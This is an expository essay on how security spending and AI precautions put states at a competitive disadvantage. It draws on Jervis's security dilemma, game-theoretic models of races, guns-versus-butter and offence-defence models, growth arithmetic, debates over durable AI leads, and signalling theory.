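# The competitive cost of security spending and arms races between AI-enabled states

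## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

The competitive cost of security spending is how far a state falls behind its rivals when it puts money, labour, computing power or time into preventing harm instead of into producing more or advancing faster. Scholars of international relations know the problem from arms races, in which states compete to have the stronger forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given it another form, because a state that insists on testing its systems before using them may fall behind a rival that does not. US president Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him as an example of an American narrative that a race with China is already under way, though they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,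 meaning AI far more capable than people.

Two hypothetical states, A and B, have the same population, the same output and equally good AI. A begins to spend a twentieth of its output on protection, while B invests the same share in factories, research and computing power. If no attack or accident happens that year, B ends it ahead, and if B's investments help it build more, the gap is wider a year later. That gap is A's first-mover cost, which is how far a state falls behind because it begins security spending before its rivals do, or without them.

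The example does not show that A chose wrongly. An attack or accident might have occurred, and the protection could then have saved many times what it cost. B might also have matched A, which means taking on the same spending or the same restraint. Matching closes the gap, although it leaves both states with less to put into growth. A's loss therefore depends as much on B's response as on how much A spends, and B's response depends on whether it sees the spending as weakness, preparation for attack, or protection.

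### Three kinds of security spending

The effects of state A's security spending depend largely on what A buys. Because arms can be used to attack state B, a tank division that makes A safer makes B less safe. A pays for the division by giving up some consumption and investment.

Protective measures, such as shelters, vaccines, cyber defence and missile defence, limit damage without striking anyone. They make it harder for B to hurt A, which troubles B mainly if B relies on being able to retaliate.

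AI precautions consist of testing, securing, slowing or pausing AI development to reduce the risk of an accident, theft or misuse. The safety tax is the performance or speed, here mostly speed, that a developer gives up for a given amount of precaution.

The benefits also go to different people. A shelter protects only A's population, while a precaution that keeps an AI system under human control protects B's as well, because the danger that Rendall and colleagues consider is to all of humanity. A pays the full cost of a benefit it shares with its rival, which is a good reason to expect too little of this kind of spending. Some precautions share less of their benefit with rivals. Guarding an AI model against theft takes a developer time, but it also protects the developer's lead, and some analysts think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived.

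### Two opposite races

The fear of falling behind can push states to spend too much on security or too little. In an upward race, state A buys arms, state B matches them, and A buys more, leaving both poorer and no safer. In a race to the bottom, A would like to test a new AI system for six months but skips the tests because it expects B to skip them, and B reasons the same way about A. Cooperation therefore means buying fewer weapons in an upward race and taking more precautions in a race to the bottom. Both races can happen at once. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to bring an arms race and a decline in safety standards together, so a government could spend heavily on military AI while cutting the tests on the same systems.

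*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the race to the bottom as a formula. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most mental work.) A state's security is U = m − ψn, where m is its own AI capability, n is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number that measures how much the rival's capability reduces the state's security. Precautions slow the growth of capability. A state that pauses alone holds down m while n keeps rising, so its security falls. Each state therefore cuts its precautions to the lowest workable level, which is below the level that is best for the world.

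More hopefully, the same formula implies that if both states give up an equal amount of capability, d, each loses only (1 − ψ)d. At ψ = 1, where all that counts is who is ahead, states that slow together lose nothing, while a state that slows alone loses the full d. But U leaves out accidents, so a state that maximises U has no motive to take precautions against them even if it has no rival. The argument depends heavily on this omission. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) a prospective one. Whether governments see the risks this way is an open question.

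### The security dilemma and Jervis's two conditions

The idea of an upward race draws on an older theory, the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz starts from anarchy, meaning that groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. Its power alarms the others, who prepare for the worst, and their preparations give the first group more reason to fear them. This cycle can happen even if no group wants a war.

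Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the British navy as an example. Britain depended on overseas trade and needed a fleet that could keep the sea lanes open. Any fleet strong enough for that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened other trading states whatever Britain intended. Governments often fail to see that their own arms threaten others. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. A government that reasons like this treats a rival's alarm as proof that the rival has bad intentions. Jervis adds that it also sees the money spent as the only drawback of its arms, and so buys too many of them.

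The dilemma is not equally strong everywhere, and Jervis traces the variation to two conditions. One is whether attack has the advantage. The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to stop the attack, and Jervis proposes a test in dollars: when a rival spends one more dollar on forces that could attack, does the state need more or less than a dollar of defence to offset it? Suppose fifty cents will do. An extra 100 million dollars on one side calls for 50 million on the other; if replies continue in that proportion, 25 million and 12.5 million follow, and the exchange dies out at a total of 200 million. Suppose instead that it takes 1.20 dollars. The replies run to 120, 144 and 173 million, and there is no level at which they stop. (Whether it pays to strike first with the forces already in hand is a separate question for Jervis, and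 one that matters more in a crisis than in a long race.)

The other condition is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is recognisably defensive because it cannot move into enemy territory. Russia built its railways with a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which hampered any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. When states can see the difference, those that want only to keep what they have can recognise one another, and they get warning when another state starts to buy offensive weapons. They can also agree to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones.

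| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Arms races are likely and striking first is tempting | The dilemma persists in a milder form |
| Offensive and defensive weapons differ | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may succeed | The safest case, with little reason to buy weapons of attack |

Jervis places Europe before 1914 close to the top left corner and most periods of history in the top right. The European example is a warning about the whole scheme, because governments acted on the belief that attackers had the advantage when trenches and machine guns had given the defence an overwhelming one.

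It is also hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, though such missiles seem purely defensive. Nuclear weapons reverse the categories. When each side is safe only because it can destroy the other's cities, a state that could shield its own cities would be free to strike, so Jervis counts city defences as offensive. The fear of defence is a rival's fear that a state it can no longer hurt in return will feel free to attack or coerce. This fear is why a protective measure can set off an upward race.

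Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, disputes part of the scheme. If defence has the advantage, every state, even an aggressive one, buys defensive weapons, so buying them no longer reveals a state's motives. A state that wants to prove its good will then has to make large concessions. Montgomery concludes that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. A strong defence may still slow arms races, as Jervis argues, but it can make states safe without helping them reassure each other.

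### Prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

Whether two states can escape a race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. The tables below use Jervis's two rankings, with 4 points for a state's best outcome and 1 for its worst. A's points come first. "Protect" means taking costly precautions or, in an arms race, holding back on arms.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating.

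| Prisoner's dilemma | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not protect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B protects, A gets 3 by protecting too and 4 by neglecting protection. If B neglects protection, A gets 1 by protecting and 2 by neglecting it. B faces the same payoffs, so both neglect protection and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use this ranking to set out the view they oppose, that a state should race to AGI because its rival will. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game scenarios about AI safety, also classifies races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits.

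In a trust dilemma, which Jervis calls the stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, but not otherwise.

| Trust dilemma | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A does not protect | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places, so exploiting a careful rival is now worth less than being careful together, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the points measure amounts and not just rank order, and p is the probability that B protects, then protecting gives A an average of 4p + (1 − p) and not protecting gives 3p + 2(1 − p). Protecting is better when p exceeds one half. If protecting alone is a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, p has to exceed seven eighths. This pattern underlies Jervis's remark that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Two governments that want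 the same outcome may still fail to reach it because neither is confident enough that the other will protect.

The two dilemmas need different remedies. In a trust dilemma, information can be enough. Inspection lets each side see that the other is keeping its word, and Jervis also recommends dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that a betrayal does little damage and shows up early. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection by itself only reveals the cheating, because the motive to cheat remains. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than one point for exploiting a careful partner would lower that payoff from 4 to below 3 and turn the game into a trust dilemma, though the states would still need to trust each other. Repetition can have a similar effect. Jervis notes that in a single round the only rational move is to defect, but that if the game goes on indefinitely, each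 side has reason to cooperate as long as the other does.

It is often unclear which table applies. *GT-HarmBench* itself classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so "the AI race" may be one game for capability and another for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that accounts for the catastrophic risks of racing has no interest in racing, except perhaps when its opponent is certain to race. That exception fits the trust dilemma. Acharya and Ramsay model this uncertainty by giving states imprecise information about what they would gain by defecting alone, so the states cannot be sure which of the two games they are in.

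Analysts sometimes leave out the case that matters, in which neither state spends. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, and both did, and its conclusion was that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built and both saved the money.

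### AI-enabled states and the kinds of evidence

An AI-enabled state is one that people still govern but that relies on advanced AI for its economic growth, its armed forces or its research, including research on AI. It differs from other states because AI may help to build better AI, so a small lead could grow quickly. Writers on the subject use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead large enough for complete world domination. If AI can confer such an advantage, a state that pauses alone risks losing its independence, which is far worse than losing some economic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain so large a lead.

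AI also seems to fit both of Jervis's conditions poorly. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and that people can use it to strengthen cyber defences or to break them. They report fears that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines. They also report the contrary view of political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

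No single kind of evidence can settle how large the disadvantage is or what states do about it. Formal models derive behaviour from assumed payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* arrives at a race to the bottom, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, but neither establishes which payoffs real governments have. Experiments record what people, and more recently language models, choose in similar games, though with far less at stake than a state has. Statistical studies compare military budgets, growth and rivals' responses across many countries and years, and provide much evidence about arms but little about AI precautions. Historical cases show how governments interpreted each other's behaviour under real danger, though many causes were at work in each. The conduct of AI companies and governments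 bears most directly on the claim, but the record is only a few years long and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

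## Models of states that divide resources between security and growth

Economists call the choice between military power and everything else a country could buy "guns versus butter." Formal models of this choice start from assumptions about what states want and are used to derive what each state would do, given what the other does. They help with the case of states A and B because they separate two losses. Security spending always takes something from consumption or investment now, and it may also leave the state with a smaller economy later. The second loss depends on what the state would otherwise have done with the money, and the simplest models leave it out.

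### A peace that rests on arms

Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models two states that face each other indefinitely. In each round, a state divides limited resources between things it values for their own sake (butter) and military power, which it values only as a means, and decides whether to attack.

In these models, the outcome of an attack is uncertain, and the odds depend on how much each side has spent on arms. The winner takes over the loser's resources and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing from then on. State A therefore compares attacking now with keeping the peace and consuming what is left after paying for arms, in this round and every later one. If State B has few arms, A's odds are good and it attacks, but if B has enough, A does better to leave it alone.

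So neither state can safely go without arms, and beyond some point more arms only reduce consumption. Powell finds conditions under which there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state would gain by abandoning alone) in which neither ever attacks. One peaceful outcome is better for both states than any other, and they can reach it with strategies that respond only to the current situation, without threats to punish past behaviour.

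This peace depends on deterrence, so both states must keep spending on arms. Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year, and spending 10 of it on arms is just enough to deter the other from attacking. Each then consumes 90 a year forever. Both would rather consume the 10 as well, but if one state alone cut its arms spending to 5, it would invite an attack.

There is no first-mover disadvantage here because the economies do not grow. A state that spends less on security than its rival consumes slightly more and faces a greater risk of conquest, but it does not outgrow its rival.

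Powell also concludes that the long-running scholarly dispute over whether states care about absolute or relative gains is unnecessary. The dispute is about whether a state would refuse a deal that makes it richer because the deal makes its rival richer still. A guns-and-butter model doesn't need to assume an answer. States in it can want only their own butter and still worry about a rival's strength, but only because the rival might use it. The formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by contrast, assumes from the start that a rival's capability makes a state less secure.

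### When one state saves and the other arms

Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, add investment. In the first of their model's two periods, which is always peaceful, each country divides its income among consumption, arms and saving. Its savings become its output in the second period. With probability 1 − q, the second period is also peaceful and each country keeps its own output. With probability q, a conflict breaks out and the two outputs are pooled. In the simplest version, a country that has spent G on arms against a rival's H receives a share G / (G + H) of the pool. This division can represent a war without destruction or a settlement that reflects each side's military strength.

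A country benefits from arms only if there is a conflict, in which case its rival takes part of its savings. Each country adjusts its budget until the last dollar spent on arms and the last dollar saved are worth the same to it.

The following result comes from solving the model's equations for a country with an income of 80 and a rival with an income of 20, with an even chance of conflict and equal weight on present and future consumption.

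| | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 20 |
| Arms | 6.6 (8% of income) | 3.4 (17%) |
| Saving | 35.3 (44%) | 6.0 (30%) |
| Second-period output if peace holds | 35.3 | 6.0 |
| Second-period output if conflict comes | 27.1 | 14.2 |

(Both countries save a great deal because the model squeezes the whole future into one period.)

The smaller country spends twice as large a share of its income on arms as the larger one. It contributes 15% of the pool and receives 34% of it in a conflict. Garfinkel and colleagues describe this as the smaller country preying on the prudence of the larger one. The smaller country has little output to lose and a lot to gain from a share of its rival's. The larger country still has more arms and gets the bigger share, but its military lead is much smaller than its economic lead. When conflict becomes more likely, the smaller country's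 arms rise by a larger proportion than its rival's, so the military gap narrows further.

This qualifies the original example of A and B, because B's investments add to what an armed rival could take. In the table, the larger country loses almost a quarter of its second-period output in a conflict, although it has nearly twice as many arms as the smaller one. Some security spending is therefore part of the cost of investing.

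Garfinkel and colleagues assume that a country's saving does not affect the probability of conflict, only how much there is to take from it. Their model therefore does not show that investing provokes attack. The predator is always the smaller country, and two countries with equal incomes arm and save equally, with neither preying on the other. The effect would be modest in a rivalry between economies of similar size.

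A rival's growth can help or hurt a larger country, depending on the rival's size. A very small rival spends most of any extra income on arms, which leaves the larger country worse off. As the rival approaches the larger country in size, it saves more of any extra income, and the larger country gains on balance because there is more to divide if a conflict comes.

Garfinkel and colleagues use the model to ask when a country should refuse to trade with a rival. Trade makes both richer, but the smaller country gains proportionately more and puts part of the gain into arms. If the difference in size is great enough, the larger country does better without trade. In most of their calculations, a higher probability of conflict widens the range of size differences over which it does better by refusing. They illustrate the model with historical examples, which they say do not prove it. Britain and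 Germany, economies of similar size, traded freely until war began in 1914. The United States, which depended much less on Japan than Japan did on it, cut its trade with Japan by more than half between 1939 and 1941. Refusing to trade is a form of security spending, since a state gives up income to hold a rival back.

### Why the arms burden is heaviest in the middle

How much a state has to spend on deterrence depends on the offence-defence balance. Jervis's argument implies that every shift towards offence makes states worse off, but Bressler, Trager and Dafoe dispute this in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They extend a model by James Fearon that resembles Powell's. In each round, two identical states choose how much to arm, see each other's choice and decide whether to attack. The rounds continue until there is a war, after which the loser disappears and the winner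 never has to arm again.

A single number, r, describes the balance between attack and defence. It is the amount of defence that gives even odds against one unit of attack. At r = 1/3 the attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance, and at r = 3 the defender needs three times the attacker's. If the attacker has forces a and the defender has forces d, the attacker wins with probability ra / (ra + d).

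States can keep the peace with little spending on arms when defence is strong, but they must spend more as r rises. For illustration, suppose that the states dispute assets worth 40% of one state's output, and that a conquered rival is worth as much to the victor as its own economy. Suppose also that war costs nothing beyond the arms and the risk of losing, and that each state gives the next round half the weight of the present one. Under the model's equations, each state must then spend 3% of its output on arms when defence has a ten-to-one advantage, 8% at four to one, and 35% at two to one. If the advantage falls below two to one, no amount of arms deters an attack, and the states fight.

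The expense of staying armed in peacetime helps to cause war, because a state that expects to spend a third of its output on arms indefinitely has more reason to gamble on a victory that would end the expense. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1% of national output in 1933 to 20% in 1938. They cite the historian Adam Tooze, who concludes that the economy could hardly have sustained or unwound such a programme in peacetime. Hitler wanted a war of conquest anyway, so the burden at most added to an existing motive.

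Once war is certain, the effect of r on spending reverses, because extra arms change the outcome most when attack and defence are evenly balanced. If two forces are equal and the attacker adds 10% to its own, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4% at r = 1, but only from 90% to 90.8% at r = 9, where striking first already decides most of the outcome. States therefore spend most at r = 1 (70% of output with the illustrative values above) and less as the attacker's advantage grows.

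Wars also become shorter as attack gains an advantage over defence. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1 / (r + 1), where r is the ratio of attack's advantage to defence's. On average, a war takes eleven operations when defence has a ten-to-one advantage, two when the sides are balanced, and 1.1 when attack has a ten-to-one advantage. Napoleon's campaigns fit the pattern. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months, and he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. In both countries, an army could live off the land and move fast. For Russia, where neither was possible, he assembled 685,000 men and lost most of them.

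Welfare is therefore U-shaped as the balance moves from defence to attack. It is highest when defence is strong and lowest in the middle, where states either spend heavily to keep the peace or fight long, expensive wars. It rises again when attack is so strong that wars are quick and one victor ends the rivalry.

The rise in welfare at the attacking end offers little comfort, because welfare here adds up both states' prospects before either knows who will win, and the loser's payoff is zero. To welcome this rise, a government would have to prefer an even chance of destruction to a costly peace. Bressler and colleagues rank a world of strong defence first and prefer voluntary federation to conquest. They also list wars that attackers wrongly expected to be short, including Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

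The result also fails if even the winner of a war would lose more than it gained. No state then attacks, whatever the balance. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. Nuclear weapons may satisfy it if each side could still retaliate after being struck. The case for a quick, decisive war therefore does not apply to nuclear powers unless a new technology, perhaps AI, lets one side destroy the other's weapons first.

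The left side of the curve is better supported. In the illustration, improving defence from a two-to-one to a four-to-one advantage cuts the arms each state needs from 35% of output to 8%. This frees 27% of each state's output, far more than either could gain by trimming its budget at the old balance. The saving depends on both states having the better defence. If only one has it, the other has to consider what its rival will do once that rival is safe.

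### How far behind a state falls

None of these models follows growth over many years, so they cannot say how far A would fall behind. Simple arithmetic gives an idea. Let a country's growth rate be proportional to the share of output that it invests. B invests 25% and consumes 75%. A also consumes 75% but moves 3 points from investment to security, so that it invests 22% and grows 0.88 times as fast as B. If B grows at rate g, A's output relative to B's after t years is

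((1 + 0.88g) / (1 + g))^t.

At a growth rate of 3%, which is fairly normal for a modern economy, A grows at 2.64% and is about 7% behind after 20 years. At 30%, which some writers think advanced AI could bring, A grows at 26.4% and is about 43% behind after the same period.

Measured in time, the two gaps are almost the same, though the second figure looks far worse. A reaches B's 20-year level of output 2.7 years after B does at 3% growth, and 2.4 years after at 30%. But at 30%, B grows much more during the delay, so it could do more with its lead before A catches up to where B was.

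A's spending also prevents losses. Suppose that attacks and accidents would permanently destroy, on average, a fraction x of an unprotected country's output each year, and that A's spending prevents all of this loss. A breaks even when x = 0.12g / (1 + g), which is about 0.35% of output a year at 3% growth and about 2.8% at 30%. Each dollar of security then has to prevent about 12 cents of lasting damage at 3% growth and 92 cents at 30%. Security costs more when growth is fast because the money would earn a higher return if it were invested in growth instead.

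The average loss does not show how the comparison will look to the people making it. An expected loss of 0.35% a year might be a 1% yearly chance of losing 35% of output. There is an 82% chance that no such disaster happens in 20 years, in which case A finishes 7% behind B and its spending on protection looks foolish. If B suffers one disaster, it finishes about 30% behind A. A government judged on the most likely outcome will underinvest in this kind of protection even when it is worth the money.

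Under this test, at 30% growth, even a 1% yearly chance of losing everything would not justify the spending, because the average yearly loss would be only 1%. This result reflects a limitation of the test as much as a finding about security, because the test treats losing all output as only twice as bad as losing half, and few governments would see their own destruction that way.

All of this assumes that A takes the money from investment. If A cuts consumption instead, from 75% of output to 72%, it still invests 25% and grows exactly as fast as B.

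| Where A finds the 3 points | A's gap after 20 years at 3% growth | A's gap after 20 years at 30% growth | Initial cut in A's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7% | 43% | None |
| Both, in proportion | 2% | 13% | 3% |
| Consumption | None | None | 4% |

In the last row, A's people consume 4% less than B's every year. This is a real sacrifice, but it does not compound. Whether the first mover loses growth depends on where it gets the money for security. A government that fears falling behind can tax consumption to pay for its protection, if its voters will tolerate it. Statistics are needed to tell whether governments do this or let arms spending displace investment.

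The arithmetic may overstate how far a country that invests less falls behind. In the textbook model of growth, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so that country ends up with lower output but eventually grows as fast as its rival, and the gap stops widening. For AI, the arithmetic may also understate the problem, because a government cannot quickly turn consumer goods and services into advanced chips or experienced researchers. If security work uses computing power that would otherwise have trained a better model, it directly reduces investment, however the government raises the money. The safety tax is likewise hard to take out of consumption.

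### Whether AI would make the gap permanent

A 7% gap is tolerable if it doesn't widen. The more serious worry is that AI would let a small lead compound until the state that is behind could never catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes this argument in purely economic terms and labels its conclusions speculative.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the US economy is eight times the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, argues that AGI and robots would change this. A country could turn output directly into more labour by building more machines, the labour would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise as the economy grew. Its simplified equation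 is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose that B's output starts at 100 and initially grows at 10% a year, while A's starts at 93 because of 20 years of slow growth. After five years A is 13% behind. After nine years B's output is ten times what it was and A is 43% behind. Yet A reaches each level of output only nine months after B. The importance of this lag depends on whether B can do something in nine months that A cannot undo.

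The equation assumes that each country grows alone, but Forethought also considers trade. If other countries trade with one another, they form one large economy, and a leader with less than half of world output would fall behind them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could pass half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

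No country makes everything it needs, however. Essential steps in making advanced chips take place in many countries, and cutting off trade would be costly. Forethought replies that a country whose output doubled every year, or faster, would soon recover even if its output fell by two-thirds.

Forethought is most persuaded by the objection that lagging countries can copy the leader's technology. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that others had developed. The same could happen after AGI, especially since most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and the new machines would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the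 world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips.

The whole argument depends on the premise that AGI will greatly speed up growth. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect this.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead lasts. It models two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Several feedbacks can widen these gaps. Better AI attracts more users, wide use generates data and experience that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The spread of technology to the lagging bloc counteracts these feedbacks, as does the time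 capital takes to adjust.

A simplified version shows why the balance between these forces matters. Feedback widens a gap by some percentage each year, and the spread of technology narrows it by another. If feedback is stronger by 10 percentage points, a gap of 5% grows to about 34% in 20 years. If the spread of technology is stronger by 10 points, the same gap shrinks to 0.6%. The initial lead is therefore almost no help in predicting the outcome.

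Sytsma ran thousands of simulations across wide ranges of assumptions, since the true values are unknown, and both outcomes appeared robustly. In some simulations the blocs converged, while in others even modest leads grew into extreme dominance. Reinvesting profits in hardware could be enough to sustain a lead, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. The laggard could also delay or prevent this kind of lead more easily, particularly if it acted while the gap was small. Leads that came from self-improving AI were generally hard to counter once under way.

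For state A, the timing of security spending may therefore matter as much as the amount. A gap that opens while feedback is strong could be permanent, but the same gap would close by itself if technology spreads fast. However, Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. His model therefore includes what A loses by falling behind, but not the risk of an accident that B takes by skipping precautions.

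Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the evidence already favours convergence, because knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a frontrunner's progress often speeds up its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. The AI company Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation by three Chinese companies. In an all-out race, espionage would spread knowledge further.

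If they are right, a state that pauses for safety does not lose everything its rival gains, because it can copy much of the rival's work when it resumes. The o1 case is good evidence for this, but it has two limits. First, OpenAI announced o1 and offered it to the public. An AI system that a company used only for its own research would reveal much less, and such systems are the most likely to speed up further progress. Second, copying takes time. Four months is a trivial delay at today's rates of economic growth but could be a long one if AI were improving itself.

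Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have for decades kept their leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads have lasted because the technologies require enormous investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a document. Arbel and Tokson see AI as different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. They accept that self-improving AI could produce a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the self-improvement.

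The two sides come closest to agreeing on hardware. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting American lead would have to come from chips, data centres and power generation, and in Sytsma's model, reinvestment in hardware can make a lead permanent even if AI doesn't improve itself. A state that funds security by building fewer chip factories and power stations therefore takes a greater risk than one that delays a model whose methods it could later copy.

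A frontrunner that wants to keep its lead also has to pay for security. It has to guard its models against theft, keep out spies and stop its companies from selling abroad, and Forethought expects the blocked sales to reduce the country's own output. B can grow faster for a while by skipping protection, but the less it spends on guarding what it has learned, the sooner A can copy that knowledge.

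## Models of how a rival reads and answers a defensive build-up

In the models so far, each state knows what the other wants and how strong it is. Real governments have to infer both, and a visible build-up is some of the best evidence they have. When state A builds a shield, state B has to judge whether A is planning an attack, whether A is weak, and what A would do once safe. Those judgments determine whether B matches the shield, ignores it or tries to overcome it.

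### What a shield reveals about intentions

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is hostile. B also believes that a hostile state would build a shield 80% of the time, because it expects retaliation, and that a peaceful state would build one 50% of the time, out of ordinary caution. Of 100 states in A's position, 30 would be hostile and 24 of them would build a shield. The other 70 would be peaceful and 35 of them would build one. Hostile states would therefore own 24 of the 59 shields, so when B sees A's shield, it should raise its estimate from 30% to about 41%.

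A state that grows more suspicious when its rival arms may be reasoning correctly, even if the rival is peaceful. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) derives this growing suspicion from a model of an arms race in which neither government is biased, although scholars often attribute it to psychological bias. Suspicion grows in the model as long as hostile states are more likely to arm than peaceful ones.

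The estimate also depends on how B sees itself. B may assume, as Acheson did in 1949, that everyone knows it is harmless. If so, it will see little reason for a peaceful A to want protection. If B thinks that only 20% of peaceful states would build a shield, the same shield raises its estimate from 30% to 63%.

The design of A's shield can reverse B's inference. Suppose a hostile state would choose A's design only 20% of the time, while a peaceful state would still choose it 50% of the time. Hostile states would then own 6 of every 41 such shields, and B's estimate of the probability that A is hostile would fall to 15%.

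In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) looked for designs of this kind when the United States was considering a defence against a few missiles from states such as North Korea. They preferred interceptors based on land or at sea that hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Such interceptors have to be close to the launch site. They could therefore stop North Korean missiles without threatening those deep inside Russia, and would be of little use to a government that wanted to disarm Russia.

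Not building a shield would reassure B just as much, but it would leave A unprotected. With the original numbers, 20% of hostile states and 50% of peaceful ones go without a shield, so B's estimate again falls to 15%. A recognisably defensive design would reassure B equally and give A some security, if such a design exists and B can tell it apart from the threatening kind (one of Jervis's two conditions).

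No government has real figures for how often hostile and peaceful states build shields. Two analysts who agree on everything state A has done can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what a hostile state would have done in its place. A must then interpret state B's reply in turn, and suspicion can grow on both sides. Fearon notes that models of arming as a signal have only one round of arming, which makes them poorly suited to studying how an arms race develops.

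### When a costly signal is believed

A would do little to reassure its rival by announcing that its shield is defensive, because a hostile state would announce the same thing. Before the First World War, the German kaiser told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy against Japan. The British did not believe him, and relations got worse.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a signal is believable to the extent that sending it would be costly for a state that was lying. The cost to an honest state adds no credibility and only makes that state less willing to send the signal. An expensive shield can therefore be a poor signal of peaceful intentions, because a hostile state would pay the same price and might get more use out of it.

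A concession also has to be the right size. Suppose B's trust is worth 4 points to A, and a hostile state loses three times as much from any given concession as a peaceful one does, because the hostile state was planning to use what it gives up.

| Concession | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to a hostile state | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3 | Both, so B learns nothing |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | Only the peaceful state |
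| Large | 5 | 15 | Neither |

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* also makes the point that a concession must carry enough military risk that an aggressor would not make it, but not so much that a peaceful state would refuse too.

Yoder separates two situations in which states send signals. In reassurance, a state wants its rival to believe that their goals are compatible. In coercive bargaining, it wants the rival to believe that it cares enough about something, such as a disputed territory, to fight for it. The two situations tempt states to lie in opposite ways, since a hostile state pretends to be friendly in reassurance, while a half-hearted one pretends to be determined in bargaining. This makes restraint hard to judge. If B fears A, A's restraint may calm it, but if B is deciding how much to demand from A, the same restraint may encourage it to demand more.

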